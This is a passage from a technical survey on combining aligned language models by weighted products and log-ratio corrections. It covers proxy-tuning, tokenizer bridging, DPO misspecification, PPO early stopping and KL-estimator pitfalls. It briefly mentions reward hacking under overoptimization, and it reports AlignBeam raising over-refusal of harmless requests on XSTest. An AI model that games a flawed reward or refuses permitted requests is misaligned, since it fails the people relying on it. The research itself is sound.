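The plain mixture remains exactly optimal for a user who wants to stay close to several references at once. Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods to which PPO alignment belongs. In the notation used here, their objective is

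E[r(x, y)] − β Σ_i α_i KL(π‖ρ_i),

where the α_i are positive and sum to one. Their theorem gives the exact optimum as

π(y|x) ∝ (∏_i ρ_i(y|x)^{α_i}) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The proof rests on an identity. Let F be the sum of ∏_i ρ_i^{α_i} over all responses, and let ρ̄ be that product divided by F. Then

Σ_i α_i KL(π‖ρ_i) = KL(π‖ρ̄) − log F.

The last term does not depend on π, so penalizing divergence from all the references has the same effect as penalizing divergence from ρ̄ alone, and the usual solution applies. In the example, −log F is 0.139, a penalty no policy can avoid because none can match both references. Le and colleagues (2024) had earlier optimized only a lower bound on this objective, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean.

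Setting α_i = w_i turns the theorem's solution into the plain mixture, but the α_i are inputs to the theorem, which gives no reason to choose these values. A preference weight measures how much a user cares about an objective such as harmlessness, not how closely the answers should follow the vocabulary, knowledge or habits of the harmlessness model's starting checkpoint. With α_i = w_i, if that checkpoint is weak, raising the weight on harmlessness also brings more of its weaknesses into the answers.

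Someone may still have good reasons to combine references, and Aminian and colleagues hope to draw on the strengths of different open models. In that case, the α_i should reflect the quality of the references and stay fixed while the preference weights change. The mixture that achieves this is

∏_i π_i^{w_i} ρ_i^{α_i − w_i}.

The references drop out when w_i = α_i and have little effect when w_i is close to α_i. If a user's weights stay close to one setting, the plain mixture is therefore a reasonable approximation to using a fixed combined anchor.

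Whether the anchor is a geometric mean also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. Aminian and colleagues find that swapping the penalty's arguments makes the anchor the ordinary weighted average of the references. This average includes every response that at least one reference can produce, whereas the geometric mean includes only those that all of them can produce.

### Dividing out the references

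To return to a single chosen reference ρ_0, a developer can use the log-ratios. For an ideal component, π_i/ρ_i is proportional to exp(r_i/β), whatever ρ_i was. The corrected mixture is therefore

p ∝ ρ_0 ∏_i (π_i/ρ_i)^{w_i}.

With unequal KL strengths, a_i = w_i β_i/β replaces w_i. At each token, the decoder starts from the logits of ρ_0. For each component, it subtracts the reference's logits from the component's, multiplies the difference by the component's weight, and adds the result. Equivalently, one can first convert each component to π_i ρ_0/ρ_i, the model that the same reward would have produced from ρ_0, and then apply plain mixing. If every reference equals ρ_0, the references cancel.

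The table adds the rewards r_1 = (2, 0, 0) and r_2 = (0, 2, 0) to the example, with β = 1 and equal weights. The components are then about (0.917, 0.062, 0.021) and (0.069, 0.760, 0.171).

| Mixture | Anchor | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.398, 0.345, 0.257) | 0.475, 0.412, 0.113 |
| Corrected, ρ_0 = ρ_1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.640, 0.320, 0.039 |
| Corrected, ρ_0 = ρ_2 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.292, 0.439, 0.269 |

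A and B have the same average reward, so the optimum keeps their ratio under ρ_0. The plain mixture loses about 9% of the attainable objective value if the user chooses ρ_1 as ρ_0, and about 17% if the user chooses ρ_2. The two corrected results differ from each other more than either differs from the plain mixture, so the choice of ρ_0 matters. An obvious candidate is the checkpoint that performs best before alignment.

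The correction is expensive. For two components, with one of their references as ρ_0, four models must run at every token instead of two.

### Proxy-tuning as the one-component case

Nothing in the formula requires ρ_0 to be one of the components' references. It can be a much larger model, and this possibility made the ratio correction popular before anyone connected it with mixing. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, wanted the benefits of fine-tuning a large model without the expense. They took a small model before and after tuning and added the difference between its logits to those of the large untuned model:

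large base + (small tuned − small base).

Proxy-tuning is the corrected mixture for a single component with weight 1. It needs only the large model's outputs, so it also works when that model's weights are private. It steered GPT-3.5 towards more recent knowledge, although the model's interface provided only the five highest log-probabilities at each step.

Their main experiment took the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the base Llama-2-7B and applied it to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. Averaged over five measures, this closed 91.1% of the gap between the 13B base model and its directly tuned Chat version, and 88.1% of the gap at 70B. The results behind these 2024 averages vary widely by measure, as the 70B scores show (in percent; lower is better for toxicity).

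| Test | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat | 7B Chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions), win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| GSM (arithmetic problems) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

The correction transferred almost all of a chat assistant's manner but only about half of the gain in arithmetic. It did worst on code. With CodeLlama-7B-Python as the tuned model, the proxy-tuned 13B model solved 65.7% of the problems in CodexEval, compared with 33.7% for its base. But the small code model alone solved 68.9%, so adding the larger model brought no improvement. The authors suggest that additional general pretraining does not help a model already specialized for a domain. CodeLlama had also been further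 pretrained extensively on code, which is very different from the KL-regularized training that the formula assumes.

Shi and colleagues extended proxy-tuning to several objectives. Their rule multiplies the large base model's probabilities by ∏_i π_i^{w_i} and divides by those of the small base model from which all the small components started. This is the corrected mixture in which every ρ_i is the same, so it needs only two extra models, however many objectives there are. They present the rule as an extension of their theory and report no experiments with it.

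### What the correction assumes

For an ideal component, the log-ratio equals the scaled reward on every response, however improbable. Training can enforce this only on the text it covers. The corrected mixture, however, generates text that is likely under ρ_0 and evaluates the log-ratios on that text, which may include sentences that ρ_i would almost never produce.

The plain mixture is partly protected from this problem because a token with very low probability under π_i loses probability in the mixture. Using the ratio π_i/ρ_i removes that protection. For example, if π_i gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and ρ_i gives it 10⁻⁸, the correction multiplies the token's probability by 10 at a weight of one half. That factor reflects a high reward if the component is ideal, but with a real component it may only reflect errors that the two networks make far from their training data.

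Several groups have since tested how well log-ratios transfer, mostly with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, took the shift in logits produced by training a smaller Qwen2.5 model to give correct answers and added it to the logits of a larger base model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the shift from the 14B model recovered 84.8% of the gain that direct training gave the 32B model. The shift from the 7B model recovered 83.9% of the gain for the 14B model but only 63.4% for the 32B model. Shifts from 1.5B models recovered even less, though these runs also used a prompt that did not match the small model's training.

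Ouyang and colleagues also compared the shifts themselves, which tests the assumption more directly. They fed solutions written by the trained 32B model to model pairs of different sizes and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting shifts in logits. Transfer worked better where the shifts were more alike. This test is easier than mixing models that write very differently, because even without the extra training, the models' most likely token matched the trained model's token at more than 95% of positions.

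The formula uses the full shift, but a smaller one may work better. On the MATH500 benchmark, Ouyang and colleagues got their best result by multiplying the shift by 0.5, although values from 0.3 to 1.5 worked reasonably well. In *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the method to problems with images, factors from 0.1 to 1.0 improved on the base model. As the factor approached 1.5, accuracy moved towards that of the small trained model.

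A weaker model can even improve a stronger one in this way. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports that the shift from a 1.5B model, which solved 30.0% of AIME 2024, raised a 32B model's score from 45.8% to 47.5%. That is only four more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each).

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, provide stronger evidence. They use the log-ratio of a small model after and before reinforcement learning as the reward for training a different model, the student, with a KL penalty towards the student's own starting point. The ideal result is

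π_S (π_T/π_{T,ref})^{1/α},

where π_S is the student at the start, π_T and π_{T,ref} are the small model after and before its training, and α is the KL coefficient. This is again the ratio correction for one component, reached by training instead of at decoding time. The small model solved 51.3% of AIME 2024, up from 28.5% before its own training. Its log-ratio raised a 7B student from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%.

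When the same 7B student learned to imitate the small model's full distribution, its score fell to about 50%. This matters for plain mixtures because each π_i contains its reference model's weaknesses as well as what training changed, while the log-ratio contains only the change.

In the same experiments, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses of up to 2,000 or up to 6,000 tokens. The longer setting moved the student further in the direction of the log-ratio but gave a lower average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 (45.6% instead of 48.8%). The researchers suggest as one plausible explanation that text late in a long response is unfamiliar to both small models, which makes their log-ratio large but unreliable. This fits their observation that a higher average log-ratio did not consistently go with higher accuracy.

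They also had to adjust α during training, because the correction for different references inherits the scale problem of the previous section.

All these tests transfer one log-ratio at a time, mostly for tasks with checkable answers. Feng and colleagues come closest to testing a mixture. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on one log-ratio and then on a second, from a pair with a different reference model, and report that the two can be combined this way. But both log-ratios came from mathematics training, so the experiment gives little evidence about conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

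### When the reference is missing or ambiguous

The correction needs each ρ_i, but developers often release only the final model. For DPO models without an available reference, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of reward models, sets the reference probability to 1, so the model's own log-probability serves as the reward. This convention is harmful in a mixture because the formula becomes ρ_0 ∏ π_i^{w_i}, which counts the references twice, once in ρ_0 and once inside the components. Even if all the references were identical, the anchor would be ρ² instead of ρ and therefore too sharp. The convention also favors short responses, because log-probabilities fall with every added token.

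A related checkpoint is a better substitute. If a developer uses ρ̃_i instead of ρ_i, the result differs from the correct one by a factor of (ρ_i/ρ̃_i)^{w_i}. This error is small when the substitute is close to the true reference and the component has a low weight. If there is no plausible substitute, the developer can leave the component undivided, which at least limits the error to the geometric-mean anchor.

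Sometimes there are too many candidates instead. In open recipes such as those for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Write these four checkpoints as B, S, D and R. The log-ratio of the final model to the base model is a sum over the stages:

log(R/B) = log(S/B) + log(D/S) + log(R/D).

The first term is the change from fine-tuning. If DPO and reinforcement learning each used their own starting checkpoint as the reference, the middle term is the DPO reward and the last term is the reinforcement learning reward, each divided by its own β. The reference chosen for R therefore determines which stages count as the objective. Dividing R by D isolates the last stage, while dividing it by B includes every stage since pretraining.

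Proxy-tuning took the second course and divided Llama-2-Chat by its base model, which transferred the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and the RLHF that followed. This suited the experiment because the large model was also an untuned base model. If ρ_0 had already been trained to follow instructions, the same ratio would have added the effect of that training a second time. The safest rule is to choose ρ_0 and the ρ_i from the same stage of training. For example, a developer mixing two DPO-trained models would divide each by the fine-tuned checkpoint its DPO started from, and use one of those checkpoints as ρ_0.

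When the documentation does not identify the reference, the regression from the previous section can help identify it if the reward function is available. For an ideal component, the points fall on a straight line only if the log-ratios use the true reference. A developer can compute the log-ratios with each candidate reference and prefer the one that gives the least scatter relative to the slope. Training error adds scatter for all the candidates, so a small difference in scatter is weak evidence for preferring one.

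### Models with different tokenizers

Mixing requires a shared tokenizer, which models from different families rarely have. A simple remedy is to match the vocabularies in advance. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* pairs tokens by minimum edit distance, the fewest character changes that turn one into the other. It uses these pairs to guide Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models with a small Qwen model. This doesn't slow decoding, but when paired tokens aren't identical, the log-ratio for one may be wrong for the other.

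Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid the matching by converting every model to the same small alphabet, the 256 possible bytes. This is difficult because the text so far may end in the middle of a token. After "hypot", the next byte may begin a new token or belong to one that started earlier, as in "hypothesis". Their method, ByteSampler, collects all the token sequences that cover the text, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text, and discards any that the tokenizer could never produce. It then groups the rest by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group to get a distribution over bytes.

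The conversion barely increased OLMo2-1B's loss on English text, from 0.85 bits per character with its own tokens to 0.87 with ByteSampler. Tokenizing the unfinished text and predicting the next character from there gave a loss of 6.94. Generation with ByteSampler is slower because each step produces one byte, whereas an average token in the English data had about 4.5 characters.

They first combined three base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The ensemble beat the best single model on five of seven tasks, two of them narrowly. It averaged the models' probabilities arithmetically, so the result shows that models with different tokenizers can work together but does not test the weighted product.

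A second experiment did test the ratio correction. It took the log-ratio of OLMo2-1B-Instruct to the OLMo2-1B base model and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with these scores in percent:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B with the OLMo log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

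On the last two tests, the combination scored far higher than either model alone. Some of the gain on MMLU probably comes from learning to answer in the required form, since the base model scored little more than the 25% expected from guessing. On AlpacaEval 2, adding the larger model did not raise the small model's score. Still, these results show that a log-ratio can work even when the model family, size and tokenizer all change at once.

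Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam, a method that needs less compute to restore refusals in models that lost them through specialized fine-tuning. It takes the 50 most likely next tokens from a small, well-aligned model, converts each to text and encodes that text with the specialized model's tokenizer. It keeps the ones that become a single token and averages the two models' probabilities for them. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the candidates have no single-token equivalent, and the default version drops them. AlignBeam usually mixes the models for only the first six tokens. The specialized model then continues alone from three different openings, and a judge model selects the safest answer.

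The method raised the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5% across five pairs of models, one of which shared a tokenizer. On WildJailbreak, which uses more elaborate attacks, the rate rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. The method also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a test of over-caution, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. In a faster setting with one opening and no judge, accuracy on mathematical and medical questions fell by 0.4 points.

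Much of the improvement does not come from the second model's alignment. With an unaligned version of the same size in its place, Llama-3.1-8B still refused roughly 25% to 52% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, and the aligned version added about 25 points. For the pair with a shared tokenizer, AlignBeam beat proxy-tuning on five of six harmful-request benchmarks, but the comparison is uneven because AlignBeam selects among several openings.

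AlignBeam also averages probabilities instead of multiplying them, which helps preserve refusals. If a specialist gives the first word of a refusal almost no probability, multiplying makes that word very unlikely even if the safety model gives it a high probability, but an equal average keeps half the safety model's probability. The result is not guaranteed to be optimal for a weighted reward, and the safety model stops influencing the wording after the first few tokens.

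## How DPO, PPO and other trained models depart from the ideal

The corrections for KL strengths and references assume that each component is the exact optimum for its own reward. The training error, log π_i − log p_i, measures how far a real component is from that optimum. Part of this error can be harmless, because if training has shrunk the whole log-ratio by a common factor, a larger exponent restores it. No exponent can repair an error that changes the ranking of responses or makes the relation between reward and log-ratio nonlinear. The kind of error a component has depends largely on its training method.

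### DPO with a limited model

The derivation of DPO treats the model as able to represent any distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses, so most reward functions correspond to no setting of its weights. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Let R be the set of rewards β log(π/ρ) that the network can express, and let annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*. With unlimited data, DPO finds the r in R that minimizes

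Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ),

where n is how often the data compare y with y′, and each divergence is between two probabilities of preferring y. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the expressible ones. If r* is itself expressible, the projection returns it and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the model has to get some comparisons wrong, and it sacrifices the rare ones.

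Their example has three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0), a uniform reference and a model with a single parameter θ:

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^{−θ}, 1).

With β = 1, the model can express only rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0), so it cannot raise the rewards of the first two responses together. Suppose the data compare the first response with the third 50 times and each of the other two pairs five times. The first usually beats the third, so fitting this frequent comparison requires a positive θ, which lowers the reward of the second response, the best of the three.

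| Model | θ | Probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, counts 50, 5 and 5 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced counts, the best response becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls below that of the untrained reference. Neither more data in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help. A user who raises this component's weight in a mixture gets less of the reward it was trained to increase. Regressing its log-ratios on the true rewards, as described for KL strengths, reveals the problem by giving a slope of −0.2, compared with 1 for an ideal component with β = 1.

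If PPO with the same one-parameter model and an accurate reward reached its optimum, it would earn at least as much reward as the reference, because the reference is one of the available models and has a KL penalty of zero.

One parameter is an extreme limitation, and nobody knows how closely a large network can express the rewards that people care about. The concern is greater for components trained as low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, because an adapter can express fewer rewards than full fine-tuning can. Shi and colleagues recommend adapters to save memory when several models must run at once.

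### AuxDPO and its results

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, based on what policy optimization ignores. Close to the reference, a reward influences the optimum only through the sum Σ_y ρ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y), with the gradient taken at the reference. In the example, this gradient is (1, −1, 0), so only the difference between the first two rewards matters. The true reward splits accordingly:

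(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The model can express the first part of the reward with θ = −0.5, and the second part would not affect policy optimization. AuxDPO gives every response in the training data an adjustable offset, adds the offsets to the model's implicit rewards in the DPO loss, and penalizes any offset that would affect policy optimization. The offsets account for the second part of the reward, so θ = −0.5 fits every comparison exactly, whatever the counts. They are not used after training.

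The argument relies on an approximation that becomes accurate as β grows. At β = 1, maximizing the regularized objective directly gives θ ≈ −1.0 and a value of 1.154, compared with 1.121 for AuxDPO, 1 for the reference and 0.845 for DPO with unbalanced counts. In this case, AuxDPO achieves about four fifths of the available improvement over the reference.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B with DPO and AuxDPO and measured how often each model favored the better of two responses. The test pairs came from RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The training data came either from the same benchmark as the test pairs or from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. On RewardBench v2, its advantage was larger after training on UltraFeedback.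 There, the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell by 8% relative to the base model with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself, training on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO, although DPO lowered its accuracy in law and history.

These gains fit the theory but don't confirm its mechanism, since thousands of free offsets could also help by absorbing noisy labels. The theory also makes the more specific prediction that AuxDPO should help most when the model can express the least, and the reported gains were large when training was limited to the last layer or a small adapter there. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB of memory each with AuxDPO, compared with 29 GiB with DPO. AuxDPO also can't repair a finished component, because it is a method for training new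 ones.

### Responses outside the preference data

Even a very flexible model learns from DPO only about the responses in its data. The loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so lowering both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Suppose the reference is uniform over A, B and C, β = 1, and the data compare only A and B, with A winning two times out of three. The distributions (0.44, 0.22, 0.33) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) then have the same loss, although the second puts almost all the probability on C, which no annotator saw. Gopalan and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses.

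This is a problem for mixing because a product of models favors responses to which all the models give fairly high probability, and none of the datasets may have covered those responses. The mixture then depends on extrapolated log-ratios.

Tests of DPO models as judges show how well such extrapolation works. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the reward implied by a DPO model's log-ratio with a separately trained reward model. Both fitted the training data about equally well. Across five settings where the data differed from the training data, the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also notes that implicit rewards often generalize worse than explicit ones, and looks for the cause in how the two kinds of model represent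 the reward.

A 3% loss in accuracy can understate the effect on mixing, because accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score. Mixing also uses the size of the difference, so a component can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still have far too much or too little influence on some of them.

### PPO: stopping early and optimizing too far

PPO maximizes the regularized objective directly, so it has no comparison counts to distort the result. Its most common shortfall is that training ends before the model reaches the optimum. An idealized version shows the effect. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of every response in proportion to its reward minus the current penalty, β times its log-ratio. After t small updates with step size η, the log-ratio is approximately

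log π_t − log ρ = (1 − e^{−ηβt}) · r/β + constant.

This is the log-ratio of an ideal component whose KL strength is β/(1 − e^{−ηβt}), which is always larger than β. For example, with reward (2, 0, 0), a uniform reference and β = 1, the component is (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) when 1 − e^{−ηβt} reaches one half. Complete training with β = 2 would give the same distribution.

Early in training, the factor is close to ηβt, so the log-ratio is about ηt · r and β cancels out. Two components that stop early after the same number of steps, with the same step size, therefore have the same scale even if their β values differ. Correcting their exponents for the nominal β values would create an imbalance, as Kruzhilov's results also suggest for DPO.

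In this idealized case, a larger exponent fully compensates for early stopping. Real PPO trains less evenly because it learns from the responses it samples, so common responses get many updates and rare ones change mostly as a side effect. Shi and colleagues trained their PPO components for a fixed 100 batches, which may leave a component well short of its optimum. Typical signs are that reward and KL divergence are still rising when training ends and that the regression slope is below 1/β. If the regression points still lie close to a straight line, an exponent can correct most of the error.

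Overoptimization is a different failure, which can make a component write bad answers even when it has no training error. The ideal component is optimal for the reward model used in training, r̂, but people may want some other reward r. The exact optimum for r̂ differs from the exact optimum for r by a factor proportional to exp((r̂ − r)/β), so a small β magnifies the reward model's flaws. Regressing the ideal component's log-ratios on r̂ gives a perfect line, so detecting the problem takes human judgements or a second, independent reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL regularization as "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can follow a wrong reward but does not correct that reward.

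Early stopping limits the damage in the same way, so raising a component's exponent to make up for a short training run may bring back the reward hacking that the short run prevented.

### KL penalties that do something else

The formula for the ideal component also requires that training apply the KL penalty as written, and some widely used code does not. Computing the divergence exactly would mean summing over all responses, so programs estimate it from sampled ones. With u = log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] for a sampled response y, three estimators are common:

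k1 = u,  k2 = u²/2,  k3 = e^{−u} − 1 + u.

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true divergence, and k3 usually varies less from sample to sample. k2 is slightly off.

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. The model affects the divergence through both the log-ratio and the responses it samples. If a developer adds an estimator to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software accounts only for the log-ratio. With k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. With k3, it averages to the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. The less accurate k2 gives the right gradient, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also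 derives. Subtracting k1 from the reward, the traditional method in PPO, is correct too.

k3 restrains the model by accident, through an extra term, e^{−u} − 1, that averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos multiply this term by an arbitrary constant, which leaves the average estimate unchanged but scales the actual penalty by that constant.

With the swapped divergence, the optimum is no longer exponential in the reward:

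π(y|x) = β ρ(y|x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y)),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For the reward (2, 0, 0), a uniform reference and β = 1, this gives (0.729, 0.136, 0.136), not far from the ideal (0.787, 0.107, 0.107). At β = 0.1, the two diverge enormously. The ideal component prefers A to B by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, but the component with the swapped penalty prefers it by a factor of only 59. On the logarithmic scale that mixing uses, the difference is 4.1 instead of 20. In a plain mixture of one component of each kind, both with β = 0.1, the ideal one would have about five times as much influence. No single exponent corrects this for all responses, because the log-ratio now follows a curve that steepens towards the highest rewards.

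That calculation treats the response as a single choice. For text, the usual code instead applies the penalty separately at each token and ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos show that the k3 version then does not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so the formula with λ(x) is only a guide.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difference matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four forms of the penalty.

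| Estimator and where it enters | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped divergence at each token | Stable |

Of the two stable forms, the correct one gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The models trained with k3 in the loss had a lower KL(ρ‖π) at the end of training. These results apply when the model trains on samples from its current version. When the samples come from an older version, as in many large training runs, none of the four forms has the correct gradient.

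The stable but incorrect form is common because GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1 and many other reasoning models, uses it. GRPO also departs from the ideal by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies at which GRPO training stops changing the model. With groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. With very large groups, each reward is divided by σ(x), the standard deviation of rewards across the model's own responses to prompt x. Even with a correct KL penalty, the effective KL strength would then be βσ(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. The model returns to the form ρ exp(r/β) only if developers both use the intended divergence and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

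The gradient is easy to correct in new training runs. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular libraries, and show that adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a factor that always equals 1 but supplies the missing part of the gradient. For a finished component, the stated β is hard to interpret unless we know which estimator the developers used and whether they put it in the reward or the loss. The configuration file should show both.

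### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now leave the KL penalty out of reinforcement learning for reasoning. DAPO, an openly released training system from 2025, removes it from a GRPO-style method. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that DAPO's developers argue a model may move far from its starting point if that improves its reasoning. It also cites a plain PPO system that improved reasoning without a KL term. A learned reward's flaws are less of a concern when a program can check the answer. Shah and colleagues found that a larger β lowered scores in their mathematics experiments, although the penalty stabilized training when the samples came from older versions of the model.

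Models trained without a KL penalty are hard to mix because very little about the reward can be inferred from the optimum. If correct answers score 1 and all others 0, every distribution over correct answers is optimal. Which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the path of the updates.

Shi and colleagues prove a general result about which penalties avoid this. They consider penalties of the form β E_ρ[f(π/ρ)], where f is a convex function. At the optimum, every response with positive probability satisfies

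f′(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − constant.

For the usual KL divergence, f(u) = u log u, and its slope, log u + 1, falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. No finite reward can push a probability to zero, so the equation holds for every response and determines its reward up to a constant. Shi and colleagues call a function with this property a barrier function. The swapped divergence also uses a barrier function, so models trained with it can in principle be mixed, but with a different rule. The chi-squared divergence uses f(u) = (u − 1)², which is not a barrier function because its slope at zero is finite (−2). A response can then have probability zero, which shows only that its reward is below some threshold.

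Without a barrier function, no mixing method that uses only the components, the reference and the preference weights can guarantee a result close to the best policy. For any such method and any number C, there are rewards for which the result falls short of the best policy by at least C, on both the weighted reward and the regularized objective.

The four-response example mentioned at the start shows how this happens. The rewards are either

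r_1 = (1, −1, 0, ½) and r_2 = (−1, 1, 0, ½),

or the same with the last two entries exchanged in both. The unpenalized components are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) either way, so a mixing method must return the same probabilities in both cases, including some q_3 and q_4 for the last two responses. With equal weights, it earns q_4/2 in the first case and q_3/2 in the second. Since q_3 + q_4 is at most 1, it earns no more than ¼ in at least one case, although the best response earns ½. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 raises the shortfall from ¼ to 250, and a large enough factor exceeds any C.

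A KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference restores the missing information. The first component becomes (0.474, 0.064, 0.174, 0.287) in the first case, and its last two probabilities are swapped in the second. The plain mixture for the first case is (0.215, 0.215, 0.215, 0.355), which correctly favors the fourth response. A weak chi-squared penalty would not help, because the components remain (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) for any β up to 1/16.

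In practice, a very weak KL penalty causes nearly the same failure. At β = 0.01, the first component makes the fourth response e^50 times less likely than the first, and the third e^100 times less likely. The exact ratios would still identify the better compromise, but training would almost never sample the third or fourth response, so a real network's log-probabilities for them would reflect its starting point and chance.

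However, the theorem is about exact optima, and training without a penalty stops long before it reaches one. In the idealized model of PPO above, letting β go to zero gives a log-ratio of ηt · r, so a component trained without a penalty for t updates is equivalent to an ideal component with KL strength 1/(ηt). Such models may therefore mix reasonably well after short runs. But the configuration file doesn't list this effective KL strength, which keeps falling as training continues, so measuring the component's spread is the only way to set its exponent. For the reasons given for PPO, the log-ratios of rare responses are also less reliable than this idealization suggests.

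### Components from supervised fine-tuning

As noted earlier, Shi and colleagues include supervised models by assuming a hidden reward r, with the pretrained model as ρ, and some reward always fits. What matters is whether that reward means anything, and the objective of fine-tuning gives an answer. Fine-tuning maximizes the probability of example responses, so with enough data and a flexible model, the fine-tuned model approaches the distribution q from which the examples came. The hidden reward is then

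r = β log(q/ρ) + constant.

A fine-tuned model's hidden reward measures how much more typical a response is of the fine-tuning examples than of the pretrained model. It favors the examples' format, length and habitual phrases, as well as any errors common in them, so a model fine-tuned on mediocre code has a hidden reward that favors mediocre code.

The hidden reward also depends on the starting model, whereas a reward for helpfulness should not. This causes errors when one model's log-ratio is applied to another, as in proxy-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning examples follow q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the small pretrained model is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Fine-tuning the small model to match the examples multiplies its three probabilities by 2, 1 and ¼. If the large model already matches the examples, fine-tuning it on them would change nothing, but applying the small model's log-ratio turns it into (0.787,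 0.197, 0.016), which overshoots. A real reward would not cause this problem, because the shifted distribution would be exactly the large model's optimum under that reward.

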